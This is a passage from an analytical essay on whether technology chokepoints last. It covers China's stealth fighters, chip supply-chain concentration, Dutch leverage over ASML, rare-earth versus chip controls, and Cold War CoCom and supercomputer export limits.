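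Capital intensity by itself is a weak predictor of how hard a technology is to copy. Battleships were among the most expensive machines of their day, yet Germany matched Britain's newest type within about five years. Fogbank, a classified material used in US nuclear warheads, cost far less, but the United States needed twice as long to reproduce it after losing the ability to make it.

### The advantage of backwardness

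The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that being behind can be an advantage. A latecomer knows that the product is possible, which its inventor did not. It can skip the designs that failed, buy tools and components that did not exist when the leader started, and spend what it saves on improving the result. Even if copying is hard, the gap will tend to close as long as copying is cheaper and faster than inventing. Cyber espionage, global trade in components, and a big civilian electronics industry should all make the latecomer's advantage larger.

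China-US Focus argues that China's armed forces can spend less and produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities by imitating American technology. It adds that backwardness is only an opportunity, which a country may fail to use. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) gives the argument some support. It attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but lists the difficulty of copying advanced technologies among the strategy's limits.

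Gilli and Gilli accept that latecomers had a large advantage before the First World War, but they argue that complexity has since removed most of it. In their view, imitation is worthwhile only if the imitator can use foreign designs without first building a whole new industrial base and can acquire the know-how before the product is obsolete. They think both conditions have become much harder to meet.

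Civilian industry used to supply much of the absorptive capacity. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today a carmaker has no reason to own a supersonic wind tunnel or to know how to apply stealth coatings, so a country with superb car factories still has to build much of its fighter industry from nothing. This argument may not apply to chokepoints where the civilian and strategic versions of a product are nearly the same, because a rival can still gain experience by selling to ordinary customers.

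### Battleships and stealth fighters

In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and more heavily armed than its predecessors that it made them all obsolete. Germany was poorly placed to respond. It had little more than a decade of serious experience building warships, and its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines. The German navy had also ignored intelligence about the new design since 1903.

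Germany still caught up in three to five years. By 1911 German companies were making modern turbines, some better than British ones. The steelmaker Krupp produced 6-inch armor about as effective as 8-inch British plate, and the chemical industry supplied better propellants. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 percent of their shots and the Germans with 2.3 percent.

China had much more help with its stealth fighter. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and it learned from Russian and Israeli engineers. It began work on the fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it as the J-20 in 2017, so the project took about twenty years, as long as the F-22 took.

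Gilli and Gilli judged the resulting aircraft, the J-20, inferior. Small wings near the nose made it easier to detect from the front, and its sides and rear were not very stealthy. It also flew with old, underpowered engines. They cite estimates that it cost $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent. Those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which is still modest given how much of the design China had stolen.

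The comparison between China and Germany is meant to be a hard test of the theory that complexity slows imitation, since China had faster growth, a bigger military buildup and better access to foreign secrets. But China's rapid growth partly reflects how far behind it started. Its economy grew by about 3,100 percent between 1991 and 2017, while Germany's grew by 88 percent between 1890 and 1916, and Germany already had Krupp and a world-class chemical industry. In the 1990s China could build only fighters based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. That it took as long as the United States from that starting point could even be evidence that imitation helped. The two cases differ in so many ways that we cannot tell how much of China's delay came from complexity and how much from its starting position.

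Gilli and Gilli anticipate part of this objection, asking whether a more advanced country would have done better. They cite a 2017 US Air Force study, which estimated that restarting F-22 production six years after it had stopped would cost about $10 billion. The Air Force would in effect have been copying its own work, with full access to the original knowledge. This is good evidence that copying is expensive, but not that the expense is prohibitive, since China had spent more than twice as much on engines alone.

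*Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019) is an exchange of letters in which Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to Gilli and Gilli's article, in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied. The article had disputed the views of Horowitz, among others, quoting his earlier claim that specific technologies are not difficult to copy and his warning that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial industry. Whether China's experience refutes that view depends on what counts as a copy. The J-20 of 2018 did not match the F-22, but it made China the second country, after the United States, to field a stealth fighter.

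### What China has built since 2019

The United States never exported the F-22, so China's progress did not weaken American leverage over any buyer. The case is a useful test of how long a rival takes to master difficult production, and China has since provided much more evidence.

Janes' *China inducts additional J-20 stealth fighters* (2024) counted about 195 J-20s in service in June 2024. Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*, cites estimates of roughly 500 by December 2026, compared with the 187 F-22s the United States built before ending production. The increase from 195 to 500 implies production of about 120 J-20s a year, which matches a Mitchell Institute estimate reported in The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam*. China has also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, from an aircraft carrier.

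If Wright's law holds for the J-20 at a 20 percent learning rate, the 500th aircraft costs about 27 percent less than the 187th. The F-22 program stopped benefiting from this kind of learning years ago, but American industry kept learning on the F-35. The Aviationist (2025) reports that the US Air Force alone had received about 500 F-35s by September 2025.

The J-20's engine has taken longer. Gilli and Gilli noted that in November 2018 China put Russian engines back into three of the four J-20s it displayed at the Zhuhai airshow, apparently because it did not trust its own. China displayed a J-20 with Chinese engines at the same airshow three years later, so it had a usable domestic engine soon after their article appeared. That engine belongs to the older WS-10 family. The more powerful WS-15, which is supposed to let the aircraft cruise at supersonic speed without burning extra fuel in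 its exhaust, has been much slower to arrive.

*China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20As rehearsing for the December 2026 show still had WS-10 engines. A prototype reportedly flew with the newer WS-15 in 2023, but it is unclear how many aircraft in service have it. Chinese state media are more positive. In *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth* (Li, 2026), a military commentator credits domestic engines with sustained supersonic flight, and experts describe the J-20 as a shift "from follower to leader." The aircraft at Zhuhai are better evidence than this commentary, and they suggest that Gilli and Gilli were right that the best engines are hard to copy.

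They were less right about whether China could field a useful substitute in quantity. *China's J-20 And J-35A Stealth Fighters Don't Have To Beat US Military* (Kazianis, 2026) applies a formula from 1916 in which a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its quality. If China has three times as many fighters, each American one must be nine times as good to compensate. The formula holds only if all the aircraft can fight at once, which they rarely can, and it leaves out pilots, bases and missiles. Balestrieri notes that Chinese pilots still trail American crews. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, 2026) describes a US Air Force analysis arguing that China attributes American success too much to stealth technology and too little to how the United States combines it with the rest of an air campaign.

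Even so, a large fleet of inferior fighters can erode an advantage that a single inferior prototype would not. Newdick offers two explanations for the old engines at Zhuhai: the WS-15 may still have problems, or China may consider the latest WS-10 good enough. If the second is right, the engine gap could last for years because closing it is not urgent.

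## Supply-chain maps and chokepoint scorecards

A government has to find a chokepoint before it can use or escape it. Chip production uses about 50 types of equipment and up to 400 chemicals, according to *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #2* (Kleinhans, 2022). Few of these are as hard to copy as a stealth fighter's engine, so analysts narrow the list with a supply-chain map. They divide production into stages, calculate each country's share of each stage, and ask how buyers would cope without the main suppliers.

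### How to build a map

Kleinhans recommends mapping three levels: inputs such as machines and chemicals, production steps such as design and manufacturing, and finished chips. At each level the analyst asks who dominates the market, what keeps newcomers out, and what the technology is for. Market shares are the easiest of these facts to get because research firms sell them, so published maps rely on them heavily.

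The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* maps the tools, materials and processes behind advanced logic chips. It gives an input the darkest color if firms from one country hold more than 75 percent of the market, and a medium color if firms from two or three countries together do. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compile most of the data and have compared toolmakers' market shares in 2019 and 2024.

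| Tool | Leading supplier, 2024 | China's share, 2024 | China's gain since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, 79% | 4% at most | almost none |
| Chemical vapor deposition | United States, 78% | 7% | 6 points |
| Physical vapor deposition | United States, 86% | 10% | 9 points |
| Dry etching | United States, 59% | 11% | 9 points |
| Dry stripping | China and Japan, 35% each | 35% | 17 points |
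| Linear and discrete test tools | China, 69% | 69% | 24 points |

Deposition tools coat the wafer with thin films, etching tools carve the circuit pattern into it, and stripping tools remove leftover coating. China gained most in test tools, where the technical barriers are relatively low, and almost nothing in lithography, the most complex category. This pattern is consistent with complexity slowing imitation.

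Like Clayton and colleagues' estimates, the colors depend on how broadly the analyst defines an input. American firms have 61 percent of the market for all deposition tools, so the category as a whole gets the medium color, although both types in the table would get the darkest. A country can also have a large share of a small market. Dry stripping tools brought in about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching tools. The Explorer assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent. The biggest supplier of stripping tools that it counts as Chinese is Mattson, an American-based company that a Beijing investor bought in 2016, so part of China's 35 percent share is within reach of American law.

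Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares markets across the whole AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the 1,800 at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese firm TSMC does 90 percent of it. The metal gallium, which China dominates, scores 9,804, and EUV machines, which only ASML makes, score 10,000.

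A concentration index calculated by firm can understate a government's power. Chip design software scores only 2,030 because the top three firms share 74 percent of the market. But American firms together held 96 percent of the market, according to Emerging Technology Observatory data from around 2021, and the US government can restrict all of them at once. Calculated by country, the index would be above 9,200.

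### Substitutes, qualification and stocks

After finding a concentrated input, the analyst has to ask what else buyers could use. Taiwan has 18 percent of the world's wafer fabrication, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), but Akimitsu puts its share of the most advanced logic chips at 92 percent. Most other factories could not replace that output. The OECD finds that a plant optimized for analog or power chips cannot make advanced logic or memory.

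Akimitsu also lists ways to reduce dependence on seven materials. Battery makers have largely solved the problem for cobalt. Batteries without it took more than 55 percent of the electric-car market in 2025, up from about 10 percent in 2020. No other material replaces gallium, but refineries outside China could recover it from the aluminum ore they already process.

Gallium accounts for so little of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, and the danger is running out. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost, doubling its price adds only about 0.1 percent to that cost. Such an input is also cheap to stockpile. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) reports that buyers stockpiled gallium after China began to require export licenses for it in 2023. China had likewise stocked up on foreign chip technology before American controls took effect.

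Stockpiles shorten the time that a cut-off hurts a buyer. A buyer with one year's supply that needs five years to find a replacement is exposed for four years. Camba (2026) reports in *The Burn and the Choke* that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars.

Before switching to another supplier, a chipmaker has to qualify the new product, which means testing that it works reliably on the production line. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* predicts that alternatives to the chip materials that now come mostly from China will take a long time to qualify. The Explorer cannot show how long qualification takes, because its only economic data are market shares.

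### A snapshot of a moving target

Like the economic models, supply-chain maps don't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same score on Akimitsu's index, but replacing ASML would be far harder than replacing Chinese gallium, which would mainly require extra equipment at existing refineries.

Market shares are also what CSET calls a "lagging indicator" of innovation, because a company may spend years developing a tool before it sells any. China's share of the market for polishing tools, which flatten wafers between steps, rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023. Kleinhans recommends updating a map every six months, which would have recorded that jump but not predicted it. CSET's data leave out tools that a company builds only for its own use, and a prototype such as the Chinese EUV machine described in The Economist's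 *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine* has no market share.

### Mirage chokepoints

In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas raises an objection to this whole approach that better data would not answer. American officials have long judged export controls by foreign availability, meaning whether the target can get the product from another country, and analysts often measure a chokepoint's strength by America's market share. Dallas calls a chokepoint a "mirage" if one country dominates the product but the target can reach its goal without that product.

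Dallas compares two Chinese companies that depended on products for which American firms held large market shares, in some cases 90 percent or more. Huawei, which designs its own chips, lost access to American design software and to the foreign factories that made its chips, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, lost access to advanced manufacturing tools, yet its quarterly revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Toolmakers could not take back the machines they had already installed, whereas a software supplier can end a license at once. SMIC also gained customers because the controls left Chinese firms with few other chipmakers to use. The worldwide chip shortage of those years probably contributed to its growth too.

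Dallas describes four ways around a chokepoint:

- A company can redesign its product to use simpler parts. Tesla did this during the chip shortage, when it rewrote its cars' software within weeks to run on chips that were easier to get.
- It can reach the same goal by another route. Under the rules in force when Dallas wrote in 2024, Chinese firms could train AI models on restricted chips in data centers outside China.
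- It can build on open-source technology, which no single supplier can withdraw.
- It can move its engineers into another industry, as Huawei did when it expanded in cloud computing.

A supplier keeps some leverage when the only workarounds or substitutes are expensive, so anyone mapping a supply chain should look for other sellers and also estimate the cost of the cheapest workaround.

Dallas concedes that predicting such strategies is partly conjecture. Dallas's example of a genuine chokepoint is Google's Android operating system, which ran on 78 percent of mobile devices in China. But Huawei was already preparing a system that it said would contain no Android code.

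The Stimson Center paper criticizes Washington for making chokepoints the basis of policy without testing the idea or defining it clearly. Some experts use "choke point" and "leading position" interchangeably. The paper's main argument is that export controls gave Chinese suppliers the customers they had lacked. China's national chip fund raised roughly $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, but early results were unimpressive because Chinese firms could buy better and cheaper products abroad until the controls took away that choice.

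China's sudden gain in polishing tools fits this account, since it came just after the United States tightened its controls in October 2022. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a counterexample. The Chinese firm Naura is a domestic leader in equipment for both solar cells and chips, but China has done far better in solar equipment. CSIS attributes the difference to the greater complexity of chip tools, not to export controls. Controls are evidently not necessary for catch-up, but they may still speed it up, and CSET thinks they almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools.

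### What ASML did for the Netherlands

The Netherlands has 79 percent of the lithography market, which might suggest that its government has a lot of leverage. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by the Harvard scholar Dylan, tested this by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials who had negotiated over ASML's exports to China between 2022 and 2024. The talks concerned immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion DUV.

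In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers and asked its allies to follow. The United States and the Netherlands made an unpublished deal in January 2023, and that June the Dutch introduced license requirements for ASML's most advanced immersion machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of the less advanced machines, using a rule that covers foreign machines with any American content. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024.

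Some of this looks like Dutch leverage. An American official called the first controls, which hurt American toolmakers, a "down payment" on allied support. ASML also kept shipping machines while the new rules came in, and China's share of its immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

But Dylan concludes that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage on its own. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked export licenses soon after Washington discovered how much ASML was shipping. None of the former American officials named Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back, and many wished they had moved faster. Their main reason for holding back was that the Biden administration valued its alliances, though some also worried that allies would remove American components from their products.

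The Dutch could not credibly threaten the United States because ASML depends on American technology. The company makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy, and its light sources come from San Diego, so cutting off American customers would have put its business at risk. Dylan argues that a middle-sized country has leverage only if the larger power cannot easily replace the product, would lose more from a cut-off than the smaller country would, and cannot force it to back down by retaliating in another area, such as finance or defense. The first two conditions resemble Fishman's tests, but the third depends on the whole relationship between the countries, which maps of the chip industry do not cover.

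The interviews are weaker evidence about what a Dutch threat could have achieved, since the Dutch never made one. Former American officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as generosity. Still, Dutch behavior in 2026 fits the finding. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend American restrictions on chipmaking tools to allied suppliers (CSIS, *New Momentum, Old Problems*). According to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, the Dutch government sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill but applied no pressure of its own. Whether the lithography chokepoint can still be used against China therefore depends more on Washington than the Dutch market share suggests.

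### Chips against rare earths

In an article published in January 2026, Camba tries to predict directly whether American chip controls or China's rare-earth controls would stay effective longer if both governments used them to the limit. Camba compares the two on five criteria and finds that the United States has the advantage on all five.

| Criterion | China's rare-earth controls | American chip controls |
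|---|---|---|
| Durability | The shock is worst at first, then high prices attract new producers | China loses the chance to learn from foreign firms |
| Replaceability | The West has ore and knows how to refine it | American and allied firms control about 90% of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for China's own manufacturers | Performance limits determine exactly which chips China can buy |
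| Feedback | Each use leads other governments to fund alternatives | Chip sales, including those to China, pay for better American chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs burden Chinese refiners | American firms can draw on abundant private capital |

Camba concludes that rare-earth coercion "burns out while semiconductor leverage compounds over time."

These are one analyst's judgments. Camba gives no numbers and no rule for what counts as durable or precise, so someone else could reach a different verdict from the same facts. That would be harder with the fixed scales that Sim and colleagues use. Camba's criteria also overlap. Durability, replaceability and feedback all depend largely on how fast buyers develop substitutes, so counting a win on each partly counts the same advantage three times.

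Camba did not test the criteria on older chokepoints whose outcomes are known, and the main historical example is ambiguous. After China's dispute with Japan in 2010, rare-earth prices rose perhaps tenfold and Japan found other suppliers. Yet in early 2025 China still met more than 90 percent of American demand for rare earths, according to the Carnegie Endowment. China's export controls that year won concessions from Washington, so any leverage it lost after 2010 had returned.

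The judgment on precision is also doubtful. An export ban should normally leave more material inside China and lower its price there, but Camba expects hoarding to raise the price. The Carnegie Endowment found that Beijing's bans up to early 2025 targeted niche metals to hurt strategic industries without disrupting wider markets.

Camba treats feedback differently for each side. When China restricts rare earths, Camba counts the investment in substitutes that follows in other countries. Chip controls lead China to invest in substitutes too, but there Camba counts the money American firms earn from the chips they can still sell. China also earns money from rare earths, and Camba acknowledges that China's cheap and reliable exports long discouraged other countries from building alternatives. If applied evenly, the argument about substitutes would count against both sides, and the argument about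 revenue would count in favor of both. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because two of Camba's three scenarios preserve the Western advantage and the third is only a temporary setback.

There is also a good case that China's hold on minerals will outlast American chip controls. Knowing how to refine a metal does not make refining it profitable. Akimitsu argues that no firm will build a refinery to compete with a dominant producer that can cut prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. The Carnegie Endowment found that many new mines and refineries outside China were struggling to reach their targets while mineral prices were low. Camba expects the new Western projects to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s, but only if they reach their planned capacity. American chip controls, by contrast, depend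 on allies' continued cooperation, and in late 2025 the US government loosened them by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to selected Chinese customers.

Camba's verdict is more convincing about denial than about bargaining. Western governments can cover a refinery's losses, and the chemistry is decades old, but China cannot buy decades of experience with lithography. On bargaining, Camba acknowledges that China's threats worked in 2025, even though the United States still had a much stronger position in chips.

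## Computer controls from the Cold War to the 1990s

American chip controls and China's rare-earth controls are too recent for anyone to know how long they will last, but the Cold War embargo can be studied from start to finish. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, Japan and most NATO members restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Soon after CoCom closed, a group of researchers published a forecast, with dates and numbers, of which computers such controls could still keep from a determined buyer.

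CoCom remained a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which the others could refuse.

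### A list that kept growing

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of goods with clear military value. The list later grew, partly because civilian and military technology were hard to separate. A 1976 report for the US Defense Department argued that the know-how to design and make a product mattered more than the product. Civilian and military factories use much of the same know-how, so this argument justified far wider controls. The report even favored controlling computers in commercial use, because they would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

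American presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet behavior, such as the trial of a dissident and the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan. The invading units had trucks from a Soviet factory with Western equipment. Members of Congress publicized cases like this, and officials learned that it was politically safer to block a sale than to allow it. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world.

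Yet the members were also granting each other more exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too. By the 1980s CoCom had a long list of controlled goods that its members often ignored.

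### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the cohesion of allies

Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union accurate, computer-controlled milling machines, which its propeller makers had lacked. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter propellers, and NATO could no longer track the submarines fitted with them. American analysts noticed the new propellers in 1987.

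Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers away before, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling them similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well." In Clayton and colleagues' formula, a complete coalition of suppliers loses most from its first defection. The Toshiba case shows that the first defection also makes the second more likely, because once the Soviets could buy from France, Toshiba's refusal lost it a sale without denying them anything.

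Washington could try to discipline its allies by claiming authority over foreign goods that contained American technology. It did so after Poland declared martial law in 1981, when European governments were pursuing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. Those governments told their companies to ignore the American rules and honor their contracts. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the embargo left the Soviet Union almost unaffected. The Dutch gave way under similar pressure over lithography in the 2020s, although a former American official said they agreed only "under significant duress." Legal authority over an ally's companies is evidently much less effective if the ally's government is willing to defy it.

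Lind and Mastanduno argue that it should have been easier to keep allies united in CoCom's time than it is now. Most members belonged to a military alliance against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of their total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia, and its members cannot block each other's sales. Washington therefore negotiates with one government at a time, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile chipmaking tools before American allies imposed their own controls. But the most advanced lithography machines come from one company, so Washington has fewer governments to persuade than the 17 that eventually belonged to CoCom.

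### How far behind was the Soviet Union?

The Soviet Union worked hard to get around CoCom. In 1963 the KGB created Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing this worldwide, including about sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had. Some Western companies helped willingly, and American and West German firms helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

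Contemporary estimates of the resulting gap vary widely. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Using documents from a KGB defector, the department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different things. Both sources also had a stake in the policy, since Mountain had run the controls and the department's figures supported the case for stricter enforcement.

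Taken literally, the later figures imply that Soviet microelectronics covered about sixteen years of American progress in ten. In 1975 it would have been at the American level of about 1964, and in 1985 at the level of about 1980.

The KGB could obtain chips and machines much faster than Soviet industry could learn to make them. In December 1992 American and Russian computer specialists compared the two countries' industries for a joint meeting of their science academies. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, report that Russia still could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns, which limited it to about 30,000 transistors per chip, while American companies were putting well over a million on theirs. Russia had never manufactured a microprocessor as dense as Intel's 386, which went on sale in 1985, so it was at least seven years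 behind.

Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of this lag to weak absorptive capacity. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new technology put those quotas at risk. They had no competitors to fear and little reason to listen to customers. Factories that wanted a new component had trouble finding a supplier, because firms in different industries dealt with central planners more than with each other. Military laboratories had good scientists, but little of their work reached civilian industry, where it might have found a bigger market. Copying made the lag worse, because by the time engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to a better one.

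The chemical industry provides the best evidence for their view. Western companies exported plants to the Soviet Union, but the economist Philip Hanson found that the Soviets remained dependent on imports and did not learn to build such plants themselves. Denial of technology cannot explain that result. Managers at one plant rejected a British supplier's instruction to "open valve A" and wanted it to read "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise." The Soviet government also added to the computer industry's isolation by forbidding its designers to use Western components.

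There is still a good case that the controls contributed to the lag. Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, because it delayed progress. Weak absorptive capacity may even have made the controls more effective. A smuggled machine arrives without the maker's engineers, spare parts or training, and a country that is bad at absorbing technology needs that help the most.

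The strongest evidence that the controls worked comes from supercomputers. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, found few cases during the Cold War in which a country of concern had secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. They called this part of the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations." Spies who obtained hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chipmaking equipment mostly failed to get supercomputers.

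### What makes a computer controllable

Supercomputers, or high-performance computers, handle the most demanding calculations of their day. During the Cold War, Western governments worried mainly about the use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. American companies made almost all of these machines until Japanese competitors emerged in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports, at first by restricting the ten or so fastest models.

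Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and their co-authors wanted to know which machines a government could realistically track. The table lists the main features they considered in the 1994 paper, with figures from the early 1990s.

| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 400 Cray supercomputers in use | About 500,000 workstations sold a year |
| Size | A large machine that takes effort to install | Tens or hundreds of chips in a suitcase |
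| Parts | Custom chips from one maker | Standard chips available worldwide |
| Dependence on the vendor | Needs the maker's support | Users replace a faulty unit |
| Software | Proprietary, with secret source code | Free or widely distributed |

Workstations, the powerful desktop computers engineers used, were hard to control by almost every measure. A dozen or more companies made them, some in factories in Asia, and owners sold their old ones after a few years. A manufacturer could tell officials where its supercomputers were, but nobody could do that for workstations.

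System integration and complements could make a computer hard to copy even when almost anyone could buy its components. Intel built a supercomputer from its standard processors, ordinary memory chips and the disks found in most workstations. The only important custom parts were the chips that passed messages between processors. But Intel had also spent hundreds of person-years on software to divide the work among the processors and keep them busy, and the hardware was "all but useless" without it. Goodman and colleagues thought the source code might be the most controllable part of such a machine, since moving the software to different hardware was nearly impossible without the code.

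The 1995 study also considered how easily owners could upgrade a machine, how much the smallest version cost, and whether the maker sold it directly or through resellers. Upgrades were a particular problem because a customer could buy a machine below the legal limit and add processors later.

A machine that sells in small numbers usually also has custom parts and needs its maker's help, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each feature contributed. Intel's machine is unusual because it combines standard parts with proprietary software. It suggests that software alone can protect a product for a time, but one example is not enough to tell how long.

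### Where to draw the line

American rules defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A good personal computer in 1998 scored about 400 MTOPS. The measure was simple, but it ignored much of what makes a computer useful, such as how quickly its parts exchange data.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued that a speed limit makes sense only if three conditions hold:

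- Some important military tasks require very fast computers.
- Hostile countries have the skills to carry out those tasks.
- Governments can control the computers that the tasks require.

The second condition is about absorptive capacity, a country's ability to use the technology it obtains. According to the study, a computer that can design an advanced fighter is of little use to a country that cannot build the aircraft.

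They turned these conditions into a range for the limit. The bottom of the range, L, is the speed of the fastest machine that controls cannot contain or that hostile countries already have. The top, A, is the lowest speed above L that an important military task requires. A limit between L and A prevents every important military task that controls can prevent. A lower limit burdens exporters without preventing any more of these tasks, and a higher one allows at least one task that controls could have prevented.

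The range changes over time. L rises as ordinary computers improve, while the speed a given task requires tends to fall as programmers write better software. Eventually L exceeds the speed the task requires, and controls on computers can no longer keep a rival from performing it. By mid-1995 this had happened to the design of the F-22 stealth fighter. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, put the Cray that its designers used at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues estimated that L was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

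They expected L to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of military research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another of operational tasks, such as battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. If L grew at a steady rate from 4,500 in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, it would double about every two and a half years and pass 10,000 in 1998. They suspected that by 2000 most military computing would be possible on machines whose export could not be controlled, though new tasks might require faster ones.

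It also described how the policy might fail. If the industry stopped building powerful computers from proprietary technology and began assembling them from ordinary building blocks, the gap between the fastest computer on sale and the fastest one that was impossible to control could close. There would then be no useful place to set a limit.

### Supercomputers from ordinary chips

The traditional Cray got its speed from a few very fast custom processors. A parallel computer splits a problem into parts and runs them at the same time on many cheaper processors. Buyers of personal computers and workstations paid for most of the progress in standard processors, so supercomputer designers could use the results without paying for the research.

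Not every problem splits well. If p is the share of a job that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors, Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the greatest possible gain in speed over a single processor:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

A job runs about 50 times as fast on 100 processors as on one if 99 percent of the work can be done in parallel, but only 17 times as fast if 95 percent can. Slow connections between processors reduce the gain further. How well parallel machines could substitute for a Cray therefore depended on the task and, to a large extent, on the software. By the early 1990s IBM was advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Some of the software for running such clusters was free.

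India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it could buy American and Japanese supercomputers only under strict safeguards. C-DAC, a computing center in Pune, built its own machine, PARAM, from transputers. These were British microprocessors with built-in links, so engineers could easily connect several hundred of them, and the circuit boards did not require advanced manufacturing. The transputers' maker had produced more than a million, and its main distributor had offices in India.

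Later PARAMs used American microprocessors. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, cites American officials who believed the machine ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, though India did not let them test it. American and Japanese companies were then competing to sell machines ten times as fast, so they still had a large lead. But the US Energy Department had concluded that data from India's May 1998 nuclear tests might help its weapons program make better use of computers running at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, a range that included PARAM's estimated speed.

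India still needed foreign chips, but suppliers could not restrict these in practice. The chips were far too small and numerous to track, and most had been free of controls for years. Although PARAM was unremarkable by the standards of the day, India could now reach that level of performance without relying on imports that foreigners could withhold.

### The General Accounting Office's objection

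In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed its controls, relying heavily on the 1995 study. Civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India could get American computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, while military buyers needed a license above 2,000. Officials approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. But 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Senate subcommittee asked GAO to examine the basis for the decision.

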